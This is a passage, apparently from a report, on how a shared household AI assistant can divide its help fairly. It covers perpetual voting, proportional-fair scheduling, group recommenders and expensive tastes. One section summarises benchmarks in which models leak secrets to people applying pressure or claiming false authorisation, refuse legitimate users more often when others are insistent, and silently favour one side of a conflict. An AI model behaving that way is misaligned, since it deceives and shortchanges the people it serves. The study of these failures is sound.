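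Majority rule gives everyone a weight of 1 every evening, so the thriller always wins by 2 to 1 and the result is 6 to 0. Maximin gives 3 to 3. On the first evening the lowest total is zero whichever film the assistant picks, and on the second only the other film can raise it to 1. This repeats every two evenings, so ties again affect only the order of the films.

Lackner proposed the weights 1/(1+s) in *Perpetual Voting*, along with several alternatives. The next table applies some of those alternatives to the same six evenings.

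| Rule | How a person's weight changes | Result if ties go to thrillers | Result if ties go to documentaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-Cost | Starts at 1 and rises by 1 after each loss | 4 to 2 | 4 to 2 |
| Reset | Rises by 1 after each loss and returns to 1 after a win | 4 to 2 | 3 to 3 |
| Equality | 1/n^s, for n people and s past wins | 3 to 3 | 3 to 3 |
| Quota | What the person has earned minus past wins, but never below zero | 4 to 2 | 4 to 2 |
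| Consensus | Rises by 1 each evening, but the winners share a cost of n | 4 to 2 | 4 to 2 |

Under Quota, each person earns a fraction of a win every evening, equal to the share of the group that agrees on an option that person likes. Ana and Ben earn 2/3 an evening and Chloe earns 1/3. Under Consensus, Ana and Ben each lose 1½ after the first thriller and everybody gains 1, so the weights become ½, ½ and 2. Chloe wins the second evening and loses the full 3, which brings her weight to zero after everybody gains 1 again. A thriller wins the third evening, and all three weights return to 1. Consensus never produces a tie in this example.

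The Equality weights are steep enough for one person with s wins to outvote everyone else if the others all have s + 1. The Reset rule is unusual because how ties are broken changes the total. A single win cancels Chloe's whole claim, however many losses came before it, so she loses less of her claim by winning a tie early than by winning one later.

### How long somebody can keep losing

A 4-to-2 result does little for Chloe if both of her wins come after a very long wait. Lackner proved that under Reset, nobody in a group of n people can lose 2n − 2 times in a row. In a flat of three, one person can therefore lose three times in a row, but not four. Consensus also limits losing streaks, but the proven limit grows with the square of the group's size. None of the other rules, including the weights 1/(1+s), has any such limit.

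Unanimous decisions can lead to a very long streak. Suppose the flatmates agree on every film for 100 evenings. Each then has 100 wins and a weight of 1/101. If Ana and Ben now want thrillers and Chloe wants documentaries, the thriller wins for the next 101 evenings before the documentary ties, because one more win hardly changes a weight when the count is already high. Without the unanimous evenings, the tie would have come on the second evening. An assistant can avoid this by leaving unanimous decisions out of the record. Under Quota and Consensus, unanimous decisions don't affect later ones anyway.

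To test the rules in less regular cases, Lackner simulated 20 people making 20 decisions with five options each. He placed the people and the options on a plane, with 14 people around one point and 6 around another, and each person approved of the nearest options. The options changed every round, so members of the same group did not always want the same thing. Over 10,000 such series, Quota and Unit-Cost did best at giving people at least as many wins as they had earned. Quota and Consensus spread influence most evenly, with a win counting for more influence when fewer people shared it. The weights 1/(1+s) did poorly on this second measure. Majority rule, Equality and a lottery in which people narrowed down the options in random order did badly on both measures. Quota also did best in most of the other simulated settings.

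*Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* examines whether an assistant can keep everyone's total number of losses low. This is impossible if two people always want opposite things, since one of them must lose at least half the time. The paper therefore assumes a limit on how often people conflict. With two options per round, two people conflict when there is no option they both accept. The conflict number C is the largest number of rounds in which any one pair conflicts.

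Even a conflict number of 1 does not protect a person under majority rule. Suppose that each week Chloe accepts only curry, a different pair of people accept only pizza, and everybody else accepts either. Pizza wins by one vote every week, so Chloe always loses, even though she conflicts with each of the others at most once.

Always siding with the person who has lost most can also fail. Suppose Ana wants pizza, Ben wants curry, everyone else accepts either, and Ben loses. The next week, Ben accepts only pizza and everyone else except Ana accepts only curry. Ben has the most losses, so the rule picks pizza and everyone who wanted curry loses. If Ana and Ben accept anything from then on, and two of the others repeat this sequence, then two more, and so on, each person who hasn't yet had a turn gains one loss every two weeks. After T weeks, somebody has lost about T/2 times, although no two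 people have conflicted more than once.

A rule between these extremes does much better. It multiplies a person's weight by 1 + ε after each loss, where ε is a small number, and picks the option that adds least to the sum of everyone's weights. For two options and N people, this keeps each person's losses below a constant times T^(2/3)·(2C ln N)^(1/3). If T, the length of the series, grows a thousandfold and C stays the same, this limit grows only a hundredfold. The best possible limit grows roughly with √T, but the only known way to reach it is to search through every possible course of events.

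Both failures can occur only in groups that grow with the length of the series. Three flatmates form only three pairs, so at most 3C of their evenings can involve a conflict. When they conflict every evening, as Chloe and the thriller fans do, the multiplying rule gives no useful limit. It can also be slow. With ε = 0.1, Chloe's weight passes the combined weight of Ana and Ben only after eight thrillers in a row. From then on the two kinds of film alternate, so the rule treats the household much as maximin does.

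### Paying for past unfairness

Many assistants already have an objective, such as finishing the chores quickly. Torres, Zehtabi and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Fairness in Decision Making Problems*, add a fairness term to it, so that the assistant maximises

quality of the new decision + β × fairness of the record including the new decision.

The number β sets how much quality the household will give up for fairness. If quality is the sum of utilities, person i's weight becomes 1 plus β times the slope of the fairness term, so this method also produces compensating weights.

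In one example, two lecturers have taught 8.5 and 3.5 courses over four semesters, and the department must assign three more. Splitting each new set of three evenly looks fair but never narrows the 5-course gap. An assistant that considers only whether the overall record is fair gives all three to the lecturer who has taught less, then 2.5 of the next three. Both lecturers have then taught 9 courses, and the assistant returns to even splits.

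Compensating those who lost before lowers quality when people are not equally good at a task. Torres and colleagues simulated three lecturers with skills of 2, 1.5 and 0 who shared two courses a semester for ten semesters. Quality is the average skill of whoever teaches, as a fraction of the highest possible average.

| β | Average quality | Largest gap in courses taught |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 1.00 | 20 |
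| 0.125 | 0.70 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 0.66 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

Most of the loss occurs at the smallest value of β, because even a gap of 5 courses requires the unskilled lecturer to teach regularly. Reducing the gap from 5 to half a course adds comparatively little to the loss.

How much compensation adds to the group's total burden also depends on the available alternatives. In a delivery problem with four vehicles, the shortest set of routes covered 74.4 units of distance. Making the routes equally long raised this to 112.1. Compensating the two vehicles that had driven most in the past raised it to about 150.6, twice the minimum, because the other two had to make long detours. In a test with 40 workers and 40 tasks, however, compensation raised the group's burden by less than 2 per cent, while the average new burden of the four workers with the heaviest past burdens fell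 from 97.6 to 50.7. With so many possible assignments, the assistant could find good tasks for those four without changing much for the others.

Looking ahead can make the split more even over time. Torres and colleagues describe two lecturers who share two courses a semester, one of whom will be on leave in the third and fourth semesters. An assistant that considers only the past splits the first two semesters evenly, and the lecturers finish with 2 and 6 courses. An assistant that knows about the leave gives the lecturer who will be away all the courses in the first two semesters, and both finish with 4. If Ana will be away in August, the same reasoning supports giving her more of the robot's time in July.

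### Mobile phone networks

Mobile networks have used compensating weights on a large scale since the early 2000s. A base station decides many times a second which phone to send data to. Each phone's signal varies from moment to moment, and phones near the mast usually have a stronger signal. Viswanath, Tse and Laroia (2002), in *Opportunistic Beamforming Using Dumb Antennas*, explain that always serving the phone with the strongest signal would deliver the most data but could give everything to one user. In the scheduler tests in *ALLSTaR* (2025), that policy starved at least one user in every run.

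The proportional-fair scheduler instead serves the user with the largest ratio

R(k)/T(k),

where R(k) is the rate at which user k could receive data now and T(k) is that user's average rate so far. This is the Nash weight 1/U applied to an exclusive service. *Multiuser capacity and opportunistic communication*, a chapter of a textbook by Tse and Viswanath, describes its use in a third-generation data standard with time slots of 1.67 milliseconds. The average comes from a fading record in which old entries lose 1/t of their value per slot. With t = 1,000, the record covers roughly the last 1.67 seconds.

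A small example shows why the ratio works well. Suppose Ana's phone can receive either 1,600 or 800 units of data per slot, depending on her signal, and Ben's can receive 200 or 100. Each phone is equally likely to have its high or low rate, and the two signals vary independently.

| Policy | Ana's average per slot | Ben's average per slot |
|---|---|---|
| Always serve the stronger signal | 1,200 | 0 |
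| Alternate | 600 | 75 |
| Proportional fair | 700 | 87.5 |

The proportional-fair scheduler gives Ana and Ben half the slots each. It tends to serve each person when their signal is better than usual for them, so both get a sixth more data than if they alternated. Ana still gets eight times as much data as Ben, so the scheduler equalises neither the amount of data nor the benefit. A household might reject that outcome if Ben's low numbers reflected a real disadvantage that it wanted to correct.

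Kushner and Whiting (2002), in *Convergence of Proportional-Fair Sharing Algorithms Under General Conditions*, showed that if the signals keep the same statistical pattern, users' average rates under this scheduler settle at a single point, whatever the starting values. Apart from a small constant that avoids division by zero, this point maximises the sum of the logarithms of the averages, which is the same as maximising their product. They extended the result to other welfare functions, each with its own weights, in which every extra unit counts for less than the one before. *On the asymptotic optimality of the gradient scheduling algorithm* (2005) covers welfare functions of this kind for a broader class of shared systems.

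Late joiners are a problem here too, because a user who starts with an average of zero gets slots even when the signal is very poor. Kushner and Whiting therefore recommend starting the average at an estimate of the level that the user will eventually reach.

The guarantees apply to the long run, which may take longer than a household has. According to *Optimal Convergence and Adaptation for Utility Optimal Opportunistic Scheduling* (Neely, 2017), no algorithm that starts without knowing how often each situation occurs can come within e of the best welfare in fewer than about 1/e rounds. Ignoring constants, coming within 1 per cent takes at least 100 rounds. A phone network can complete that many in a fraction of a second, but a household that chooses one film a week would need nearly two years.

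The scheduler also needs current information about how much each user would gain. In the textbook's simulations, total throughput rose with the number of users when they stood still or walked, since somebody's signal was usually near its peak. At 30 kilometres an hour, throughput hardly rose, because the signal had changed by the time the base station acted on the phone's report. An assistant that relies on last month's preferences would lose the same advantage.

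Proportional fairness is still standard practice, and *Radio Resource Management for the Uplink of Hybrid Beamforming Systems* (2026) adopts it for that reason. But it can be abused. In *PRB Starvation at Slot Time via Rank Indicator Inflation* (2026), false signal reports raised one user's share of the slots from about a quarter to about 95 per cent.

### Recommending films to a group

Film recommenders usually predict how much each person would like each film. For a group, a recommender can average these predictions, which favours the majority, or consider only one member, which ignores everyone else. Maria Stratigi and colleagues proposed a method in 2020 that moves between the two as the series goes on:

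score = (1 − a) × group average + a × prediction for the least satisfied member.

Here a is the gap in satisfaction between the most and least satisfied members in the previous round, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each of the n members has a weight of (1 − a)/n, and the least satisfied member has an extra a. If everyone was equally satisfied, the recommender uses the average. If one member was delighted and another miserable, it considers almost only the miserable member's wishes.

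Suppose the flatmates can choose among three kinds of film, with the following predictions.

| Film | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| Crime documentary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.53 |
| Nature documentary | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.40 |

On the first evening, a is 0 and the thriller wins. Afterwards Ana's satisfaction is 0.9 and Chloe's is 0.1, so a becomes 0.8, the gap between them. On the second evening, the nature documentary wins with a score of 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.80, against 0.59 for the crime documentary and 0.20 for the thriller. Ben is now the least satisfied, the gap is again 0.8, and the thriller wins the third evening.

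The recommender will keep alternating between the two extremes and never reach the compromise, because it gives a lot of weight to one evening and none to the others. Over two evenings, alternating gives Ana, Ben and Chloe 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 points. Two crime documentaries would give them 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2, which is better by the sum, by maximin and by Nash welfare.

A longer memory helps the recommender balance the group's wishes. If it uses each person's average satisfaction so far, the first three films are the same, but the gap before the fourth evening is only 0.3. The crime documentary then scores 0.553 and narrowly beats the nature documentary at 0.550. Chloe's claim still rules out another thriller, but Ana's and Ben's wishes now count as well.

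Weights can also change for reasons unrelated to past losses. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) proved in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* that if people have different beliefs, a plan that is Pareto-optimal by their own expectations must give more weight over time to whoever predicted the machine's observations better. In their example, Alice is 90 per cent sure that a robot will see a cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. Both would rather give the whole cake to whoever turns out to be right, which has an expected value of 27 for each of them, than take half each, which is worth 20. The change in weights is the outcome of a bet that both people were glad to make, so it can keep favouring the same person, whereas compensating weights shift toward whoever has been losing.

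### When one evening matters more than another

Rules that count wins assume that later gains can offset earlier losses and that all wins are equally valuable. Suppose the first of 22 film nights is Chloe's birthday, when a documentary would be worth 10 points to her. On every other evening, each person's preferred film is worth 1 point to them. The table compares weights based on the number of wins with weights based on total utility. Everyone starts with a balance of 1.

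| Record used for the weights | Ana gains | Ben gains | Chloe gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of wins | 15 | 15 | 7 |
| Total utility | 21 | 21 | 10 |

If the assistant counts wins, Chloe loses her birthday by two votes to one and later gets seven ordinary evenings. If it adds up utility, the documentary wins on her birthday by 10 to 2, which raises her balance to 11, and thrillers win the next 21 evenings. Everyone does better when the assistant adds up utility, because Chloe gives up seven ordinary evenings for one she values more than all seven combined. In the closing discussion of *Perpetual Voting*, Lackner suggests such compromises, in which people who give way on somebody else's critical issue get higher priority later.

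This works only if the assistant knows how much the birthday matters. Asking Chloe is less risky than it may seem, because the larger the gain she claims, the less weight she gets afterwards. If she said 10 on an ordinary evening, she would gain 1 point and then have to watch 21 thrillers. Understating a gain is more tempting, since someone who seems to get little from the winning film keeps a high weight.

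Counting wins causes even more trouble when one record covers different kinds of decision. If Chloe has chosen twenty takeaways and Ana none, a simple count gives Ana priority in choosing the summer holiday, because it gives a takeaway the same weight as a holiday. The household can keep separate records for decisions of different importance, or assign each decision points in advance.

Better numbers do not help with losses that no later win can repair. If Ben misses a job interview because the assistant sent the shared car to collect Ana's shopping, choosing his favourite films for months will not get him the job. Recording the missed interview as a loss of 1,000 points would make things worse, because the assistant would then let him decide trivial matters for years while the others lost out. The assistant has to put the serious need first, as when Chloe breaks her leg, regardless of who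 has lost before.

Compensation also has to come before the person leaves. Under the multiplying rule with ε = 0.1, Chloe loses eight evenings before she wins one. If she moves out after the eighth, she never benefits from her higher weight. Weights that change slowly therefore suit a family better than a flat where people stay for a few months.

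## How compensating weights come to favour demanding and persistent people

When a rule favours whoever has fared worst, its effect depends on how the assistant measures that. If it measures satisfaction, people who are hard to please seem badly off even when it serves them often. If it counts refusals, people who ask a lot accumulate more of them. If a language model reads everyone's messages and makes the decision itself, it may give more to whoever writes most forcefully. Each of these can cause drift, an unintended and lasting shift of service toward one person, even when nobody lies.

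### Being hard to please

Suppose Ana and Ben share the robot for 30 evenings. An evening is worth 1 point to Ana but only 0.5 to Ben, who finds fault with the cooking. If the robot always serves whoever has the lower total, it gives one evening to Ana and two to Ben, then repeats the pattern. Ben ends up with 20 evenings and Ana with 10, and each has 10 points.

Other rules divide the evenings very differently. The table uses the weights 1/U^p from the household's earlier choice of rules, where U is a person's total so far. A larger p favours the worse-off person more strongly.

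| Rule | Ana's evenings | Ben's evenings | Ana's points | Ben's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (p = 0) | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| p = ½ | 20 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Nash welfare (p = 1) | 15 | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |
| p = 2 | 12 | 18 | 12 | 9 |
| Equal totals (very large p) | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

A short calculation explains the pattern. Let g be Ben's gain per evening, and let a and b be the numbers of evenings that Ana and Ben have had. Ana's weighted gain from the next evening is 1/a^p, and Ben's is g/(g·b)^p. The division settles where these are equal, which gives

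b/a = g^((1−p)/p).

When p is below 1, the exponent is positive, so Ben gets fewer evenings the less he enjoys them. When p is above 1, the exponent is negative and he gets more. Equal totals give most of the service to the person who gains least from it. If Ben's gain per evening fell to 0.1, he would get 27 evenings and Ana 3, although his 27 evenings would bring him only 2.7 points.

Now suppose that Ben's true gain is 1 per evening and he reports 0.5. The assistant receives the same numbers as before, so it again gives him 20 evenings. He now actually has 20 points and Ana has 10. The assistant cannot tell from the reports alone whether his true gain is 1 or 0.5.

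At p = 1 the exponent is zero and g drops out, so Ben gets 15 evenings whether he reports 1, 0.5 or 0.1. The same invariance to rescaling left the ranking by Nash welfare unchanged when Chloe tripled her numbers. Halving Ben's numbers doubles his weight but also halves the gain it multiplies, so the two changes cancel.

Two details of the record can undo this protection. The first is the small starting balance that prevents division by zero. If everyone starts with 1 point and Ben rates each evening at 0.01, his weighted gain is 0.01/(1 + 0.01b), which equals 1/(100 + b). Ana's is 1/(1 + a), so she gets all 30 evenings. The assistant can avoid this by setting each person's starting balance to the value that person gives a typical evening.

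The choice of zero point also matters, because adding to Ana's numbers changes the result even though multiplying Ben's does not. Suppose Ana says that she is fairly content even without the robot, and the assistant credits her with 6 points for that. If both value an evening at 1, the assistant then maximises (6 + a) × b and gives Ben 18 evenings and Ana 12, three fewer than she would otherwise get. The record should therefore contain only what people gain from the assistant, not how happy they are in general.

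### Asking often

Suppose Ana asks for the robot on all 40 evenings, and Ben asks on every fourth. Only Ana asks on 30 evenings, and the two compete for the other ten.

If the assistant counts past service, Ben has always had less than Ana when he asks, so he wins all ten contests. Ana gets 30 evenings and Ben gets 10. If the assistant instead favours whoever has been refused more often, the first contest is a tie at zero. Suppose Ben gets that evening. Ana then has one refusal and wins the next contest, which makes them level again. They split the ten contested evenings this way, so Ana gets 35 evenings in total and Ben gets 5. The perpetual voting rules that raise a person's weight after each loss also count refusals, whereas the weights 1/(1+s) count past wins.

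The division into 35 and 5 is defensible. Nobody else wanted the robot on those 30 evenings, so Ben lost nothing when Ana used it, and each of them got half of the evenings they both wanted. The token counter for language-model servers gives idle clients no credit for a similar reason.

That defence fails once refusals can accumulate when the robot isn't choosing between people. Suppose Ana also asks every evening for something the robot cannot do, such as carrying the sofa downstairs, and it records each refusal. She has three refusals before Ben first asks, stays ahead of him from then on, and gets all 40 evenings. She may be scheming, but people who are optimistic about what a robot can do will produce the same record.

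Counting the share of a person's requests the assistant has refused, rather than the number, reduces the problem but does not remove it. The table gives Ana's evenings, then Ben's.

| What the assistant counts | Ana makes only real requests | Ana adds one hopeless request per round |
|---|---|---|
| Past service | 30, 10 | 30, 10 |
| Number of refusals | 35, 5 | 40, 0 |
| Share of requests refused | 32, 8 | 35, 5 |

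When all requests are real, counting shares gives both people the same success rate of 80 per cent (32 out of 40 and 8 out of 10). Ben loses three evenings if there is one hopeless request per round, and nine per round would leave him with only one evening. Past service is the only one of the three records that hopeless requests cannot change, because a refused request delivers nothing.

### Insistent wording

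A written formula ignores tone, but forceful messages can still raise its inputs if a language model estimates from them how much each person wants an evening. Suppose Ana and Ben want each evening equally, but Ben's messages lead the model to put his gain at 1.5 instead of 1. If the assistant divides each person's estimated gain by the number of evenings they have had (a for Ana, b for Ben), the division settles where 1.5/b = 1/a, so Ben gets 18 of 30 evenings and Ana gets 12. If it divides by total recorded gain instead, and records 1.5 for each of Ben's evenings, the exaggeration cancels and each gets 15.

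Many assistants have no formula at all. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, warn that models trained to serve one user have no rule for conflicts between several, and may instead favour assertive wording or roles that appear often. They built a set of tests called Muses-Bench and applied it to 26 models. The tests do not vary how assertively people write, but they do measure how models handle competing requests:

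- In the instruction tests, two to ten simulated colleagues give a model instructions, some of which conflict. Each colleague has a stated level of authority, and the model must follow the higher one in a conflict. One set of 304 scenarios tests whether the model accepts the right instructions, and another set of 1,298 tests whether it carries them out.
- In the access tests, the model guards a confidential item over as many as ten rounds. It must give the item to the people on a list and to nobody else. In some of the 216 scenarios' variants, people who are not on the list claim false authorisation, play a role, or apply pressure by stressing urgency.
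- In the meeting tests, also 216 scenarios, the model must find a time that suits every required participant. In half of them, people reveal some of their constraints only when the model asks.

The table gives scores out of 100 for six of the models. A model's score for choosing instructions falls when it accepts something it should refuse or refuses something it should accept.

| Model | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Keeping the secret | Serving people on the list | Scheduling meetings |
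|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 69.5 | 85.7 | 97.0 | 72.8 | 68.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

Nearly all the models were less accurate when colleagues' instructions conflicted. GPT-5.6-Sol carried out 94.2 per cent of the requirements when the instructions were compatible and 86.8 per cent when they conflicted. The smaller Claude-Haiku-4.5 fell from 86 to 62 per cent. But rank determined the right answer in these tests, so a model got full marks for obeying a chief executive over an intern. A high score is therefore little evidence of how a model would divide its help between equals, such as flatmates.

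The access tests come closer to measuring the effect of insistence. Pressure alone made little difference, since scores were fairly stable across the kinds of attack. Repetition mattered more for some models. Claude-Sonnet-4.5's score for keeping the secret fell from 98.6 after its first response to 77.8 after its last, while GPT-5.2's stayed at 100 throughout. To find out whether the presence of other people caused the decline, Yang and colleagues repeated the scenarios with one person speaking to the model at a time. Claude-Sonnet-4.5's score then fell only a third as much. The three other models they checked revealed more when the attacker was the only person speaking to them.

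Insistent people can also harm others without gaining anything themselves. GPT-5.2 granted 99.5 per cent of authorised users' requests when no unauthorised people were present, but only 60.3 per cent when there were some. Their presence seems to have made the model refuse everybody more often. In a household, one flatmate's constant demands might likewise make an assistant refuse the other two more often.

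In a further test, the researchers gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior title and told the models that authority depended on who owned the task. Claude-Sonnet-4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, which suggests that it still gave some weight to seniority despite the instructions. Three other models hardly changed. A model may therefore respond to a cue that it should ignore, but this test used job titles, so it does not show whether models also respond to an insistent tone.

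Conflicts between instructions of equal rank are more like those in a shared flat. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) tested five small and medium-sized models on pairs of opposing instructions, with no rule about which took priority. When asked directly, the models often identified the instructions as incompatible, but they rarely mentioned the conflict while doing the task. They frequently favoured one side, sometimes even in apparent compromises. The tests were single exchanges in English, and another language model judged the answers. The models' silence matters for drift because Ana cannot object to a preference for Ben that she doesn't know about.

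Research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, suggests how such a preference might arise. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes a moral form, in which a model sides with whoever describes a conflict to it. This shows when the model clears both people of blame after each tells their own version. If Ben complains to the assistant after every quarrel and Ana never does, the assistant might hear and endorse only his version. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) reviews studies in which models frequently adopted a user's false suggestion after the user pushed back. But those studies involved one user, so giving in took nothing from anyone else.

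*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) includes a second person who presses the model, but the model is supposed to represent only the first. A test of whether assistants favour the more insistent of two people with equal claims would keep both people's needs the same, change only how forcefully or how often each one writes, and then swap the two styles. Muses-Bench has most of what such a test requires, including simulated users whose temperaments range from calm to aggressive.

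### Do expensive tastes deserve compensation?

If Ben really does enjoy each evening half as much as Ana, it is not obvious that giving him 20 evenings is a mistake. Philosophers discuss this question as the problem of expensive tastes. Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, introduces it with a wealthy man who is writing his will. One of his children is blind, another is a playboy with expensive tastes, and a third is a poet with humble needs. The argument against equalising their welfare has five steps:

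1. Suppose fairness requires everyone to have equal welfare, meaning equal enjoyment or equal success in getting what they want.
2. Someone who is happy only with champagne needs more money to reach a given level of welfare than someone who is happy with beer.
3. Fairness would then require giving the champagne drinker more money.
4. But it is not fair to give someone more money just for having champagne tastes.
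5. So fairness does not require equal welfare.

The argument is valid, and its force depends on the fourth step. Dworkin himself favours equal resources, which in this household means something like 15 evenings each. He also points out that people who enjoy their lives equally may judge them by different standards. In his example, Jack and Jill are equally healthy and successful and enjoy their days about equally. Jack thinks any busy life is valuable, while Jill is so demanding that she rates her own life low. Dworkin sees no reason to transfer anything from Jack to Jill, because only their beliefs differ. An assistant that asks for a score out of ten after dinner has the same problem, since Ben may give a 5 and Ana a 9 to meals they found equally pleasant.

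Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, accepts that the argument defeats equal welfare but denies that it supports equal resources. He thinks step 4 is true of some expensive tastes and false of others, depending on whether people are responsible for them. Dworkin's character Louis deliberately taught himself to want plovers' eggs and ancient claret, and Cohen agrees that other people should not have to pay for them. Cohen's own character Paul loves photography, which he cannot afford, and cannot help hating fishing, which is cheaper. Cohen would subsidise Paul's photography, because Paul did not choose to have a taste that is expensive to satisfy.

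Dworkin makes an exception for cravings that people wish they didn't have, which he treats as handicaps. Cohen replies that this leaves out people like Paul, who may be glad to love photography and regret only that it is expensive.

Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, also makes responsibility central, but distinguishes two senses of it. People are never entirely responsible for how their preferences arose, since upbringing and biology always play a part, but they may still be able to change those preferences now, with some effort or sacrifice. He concludes that holding people responsible for whether they change their preferences is compatible with compensating them, at least until they could reach the same level as others by adapting.

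To apply his condition to the 30 evenings, suppose Ben could learn to enjoy the robot's cooking enough to get 0.8 points an evening, but no more. Equal totals at that rate would require about 17 evenings for Ben and 13 for Ana. If he makes the effort, they finish almost level. If he doesn't, he finishes with 8.5 points, and on this view the remaining shortfall is his responsibility. He would get 20 evenings if he could not change at all, and 15 if he could come to enjoy them as much as Ana does.

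Dworkin later argued that such responsibility-based views either amount to ordinary equality of welfare or rely on an unsound idea of luck. *Welfare Luck Egalitarianism and Expensive Tastes* defends them against both objections.

Both sides agree that low satisfaction sometimes reflects a real need. Ben may enjoy his evenings less because he is ill, in pain or depressed. Cohen's examples include a man who moves his arms easily but suffers severe pain afterwards, and people who need more heating than others to feel comfortable. Dividing resources equally does nothing for them. If Ben is in pain, he may deserve the 20 evenings that looked like a reward for fussiness, and the 15 that Nash welfare gives him may be too few. The invariance that protects Ana from Ben's exaggeration also makes the assistant ignore a real difference of the same size.

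Measuring satisfaction can also disadvantage people who need more than they seem to. Cohen mentions Tiny Tim, who cannot walk unaided but is naturally happy. Egalitarians would still give him a wheelchair. Suppose Chloe is like him and gains 1.5 points from each evening, compared with Ana's 1. Equalising their totals over 30 evenings would give Chloe 12 evenings and Ana 18, which would penalise Chloe for making the best of things.

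To apply Cohen's distinction, an assistant would have to find out why each person is dissatisfied, which is often impossible. Cohen observes that with many grumpy people it is hard to say whether they are to blame for their grumpiness. He also notes the objection that a state that monitored everyone's happiness would be intolerably intrusive, and the same could be said of a household robot that did so.

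He also asks, more practically, whether the person could now overcome the disadvantage, perhaps with help. If Ben dislikes the meals because they are too salty, the assistant should change the recipe. Once Ben gains 1 point per evening, equalising their totals gives each person 15 evenings and 15 points, whereas compensating him with extra evenings left both with 10 points.

### Complaints as a measure of need

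Cities provide large-scale evidence of what happens when service depends on who speaks up. New York residents report fallen trees, potholes and similar problems through a system called 311, which receives more than 3 million reports a year. The parks department prioritizes street-tree problems that are more hazardous, but also those that residents reported earlier or more often.

It is difficult to find out whether some neighbourhoods complain too little or simply have fewer problems, because nobody records when a branch cracked. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, solved this by using repeated reports of the same problem. The first report proves that the problem exists. The rate at which other residents then report it indicates how quickly people in that area tend to report things. In the simplest version,

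reporting rate = number of later reports ÷ total days on which such reports could arrive,

and the average wait for a first report is 1 divided by that rate. If a set of damaged trees stayed open to further reports for 100 days in total and drew 20 of them, the rate would be 0.2 a day and the expected wait five days. Ten reports would imply a wait of ten days. The full method also adjusts for the type of problem and for how dangerous an inspector judged it to be.

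Liu and colleagues applied this to more than 200,000 requests about New York's street trees and to a larger set of reports from Chicago. Some neighbourhoods reported comparable problems three times as quickly as others. In New York, reporting was faster in neighbourhoods with higher incomes and larger shares of graduates and white residents. The first report of a hazardous, average-sized tree in poor condition took an estimated 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 in Queens.

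In Manhattan, the city typically resolved the most dangerous problems within 2 days of when they arose, but in Queens it took 14 days. Reporting delays explain only part of this gap, because inspections and repairs also took longer in Queens. Bronx residents reported such problems quickly, but the city still resolved them slowly. If the city had resolved equally dangerous problems equally fast, Manhattan residents would have waited about twice as long as they did, and Queens residents about two fifths as long.

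The parks department case shows why a household should not treat the number of complaints as a measure of need, even if everyone is honest. An assistant that did so would help Ana with a blocked sink sooner than it would help Chloe, merely because Ana mentions problems at once. The department did not use compensating weights, so this is not a case of drift in the narrow sense.

The remedies proposed for the city are to rank problems by when they probably began instead of when somebody reported them, put more staff where reports come late, and send inspectors to areas that report little. None of these requires people to complain more. Similarly, a household robot can check the laundry basket itself or ask Chloe each week what she needs. The statistical method transfers less well because it relies on several people independently noticing the same problem, which works for an overflowing bin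 but not for Chloe's backache.

### Safeguards and their costs

Counting service instead of complaints is the simplest safeguard. It limits Ben to 15 evenings however dissatisfied he says he is, and Ana gains nothing from requests that have no chance of being granted. But it also treats every request as equally important. If Ana asks for the robot on all 40 evenings because she cannot lift anything after an operation, she will still lose every contest to Ben because he has always had less service. Someone who depends on the assistant every day will always seem to be ahead. Counting service therefore works best when people's needs are similar.

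A cap on weights limits how much any history of losses can count. Suppose the assistant counts refusals but never credits anyone with more than three. Ana's hopeless requests bring her to three before Ben first asks, and Ben reaches the cap after losing three contests. If the assistant then breaks ties by turns, starting with Ben, he wins four of his remaining seven contests, so Ana gets 36 evenings and he gets 4. That is better for him than getting none, but the cap also means that somebody with thirty genuine refusals has no more claim than somebody with three.

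In shared decisions, a cap on weights can bring back the original problem. Chloe can outvote Ana and Ben, who both want thrillers, only if her weight is more than twice each of theirs. If no weight may exceed 1.5 times the lowest, the household will always watch thrillers, and if the limit is exactly twice the lowest, Chloe can at best tie. The cap must therefore be a multiple higher than the number of people someone may have to outvote, which in a larger group leaves considerable room for exaggeration.

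Discounting, in which old entries fade from the record, removes stale claims but does little about steady ones, so on its own it favours people who never stop complaining. If the record keeps 90 per cent of its value each round, Ana, whose hopeless requests are refused every round, builds up a balance close to 10. Ben's balance can never exceed 2.9, even if he loses every contest, because he asks only every fourth evening and his refusals fade in between. Ana still gets all 40 evenings. Slow fading also does little about Ben's fussiness, because his past evenings and Ana's fade at the same rate. Somebody who is too ill to ask for a week loses about half of any earlier claim.

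Normalising utilities means rescaling each person's numbers to a common range before comparing them. This gives maximin the protection against differences in scale that Nash welfare already has. If the assistant divides each person's numbers by the value of their average evening, Ben's 0.5 becomes 1, and equalising the totals gives him 15 evenings.

The choice of range matters a great deal. Suppose Ana values all 30 evenings at 1, while Chloe values one evening at 10 and the others at 1. The table compares two ways of normalising these values, each followed by maximin.

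| How the assistant normalises | Chloe's share | Ana's share |
|---|---|---|
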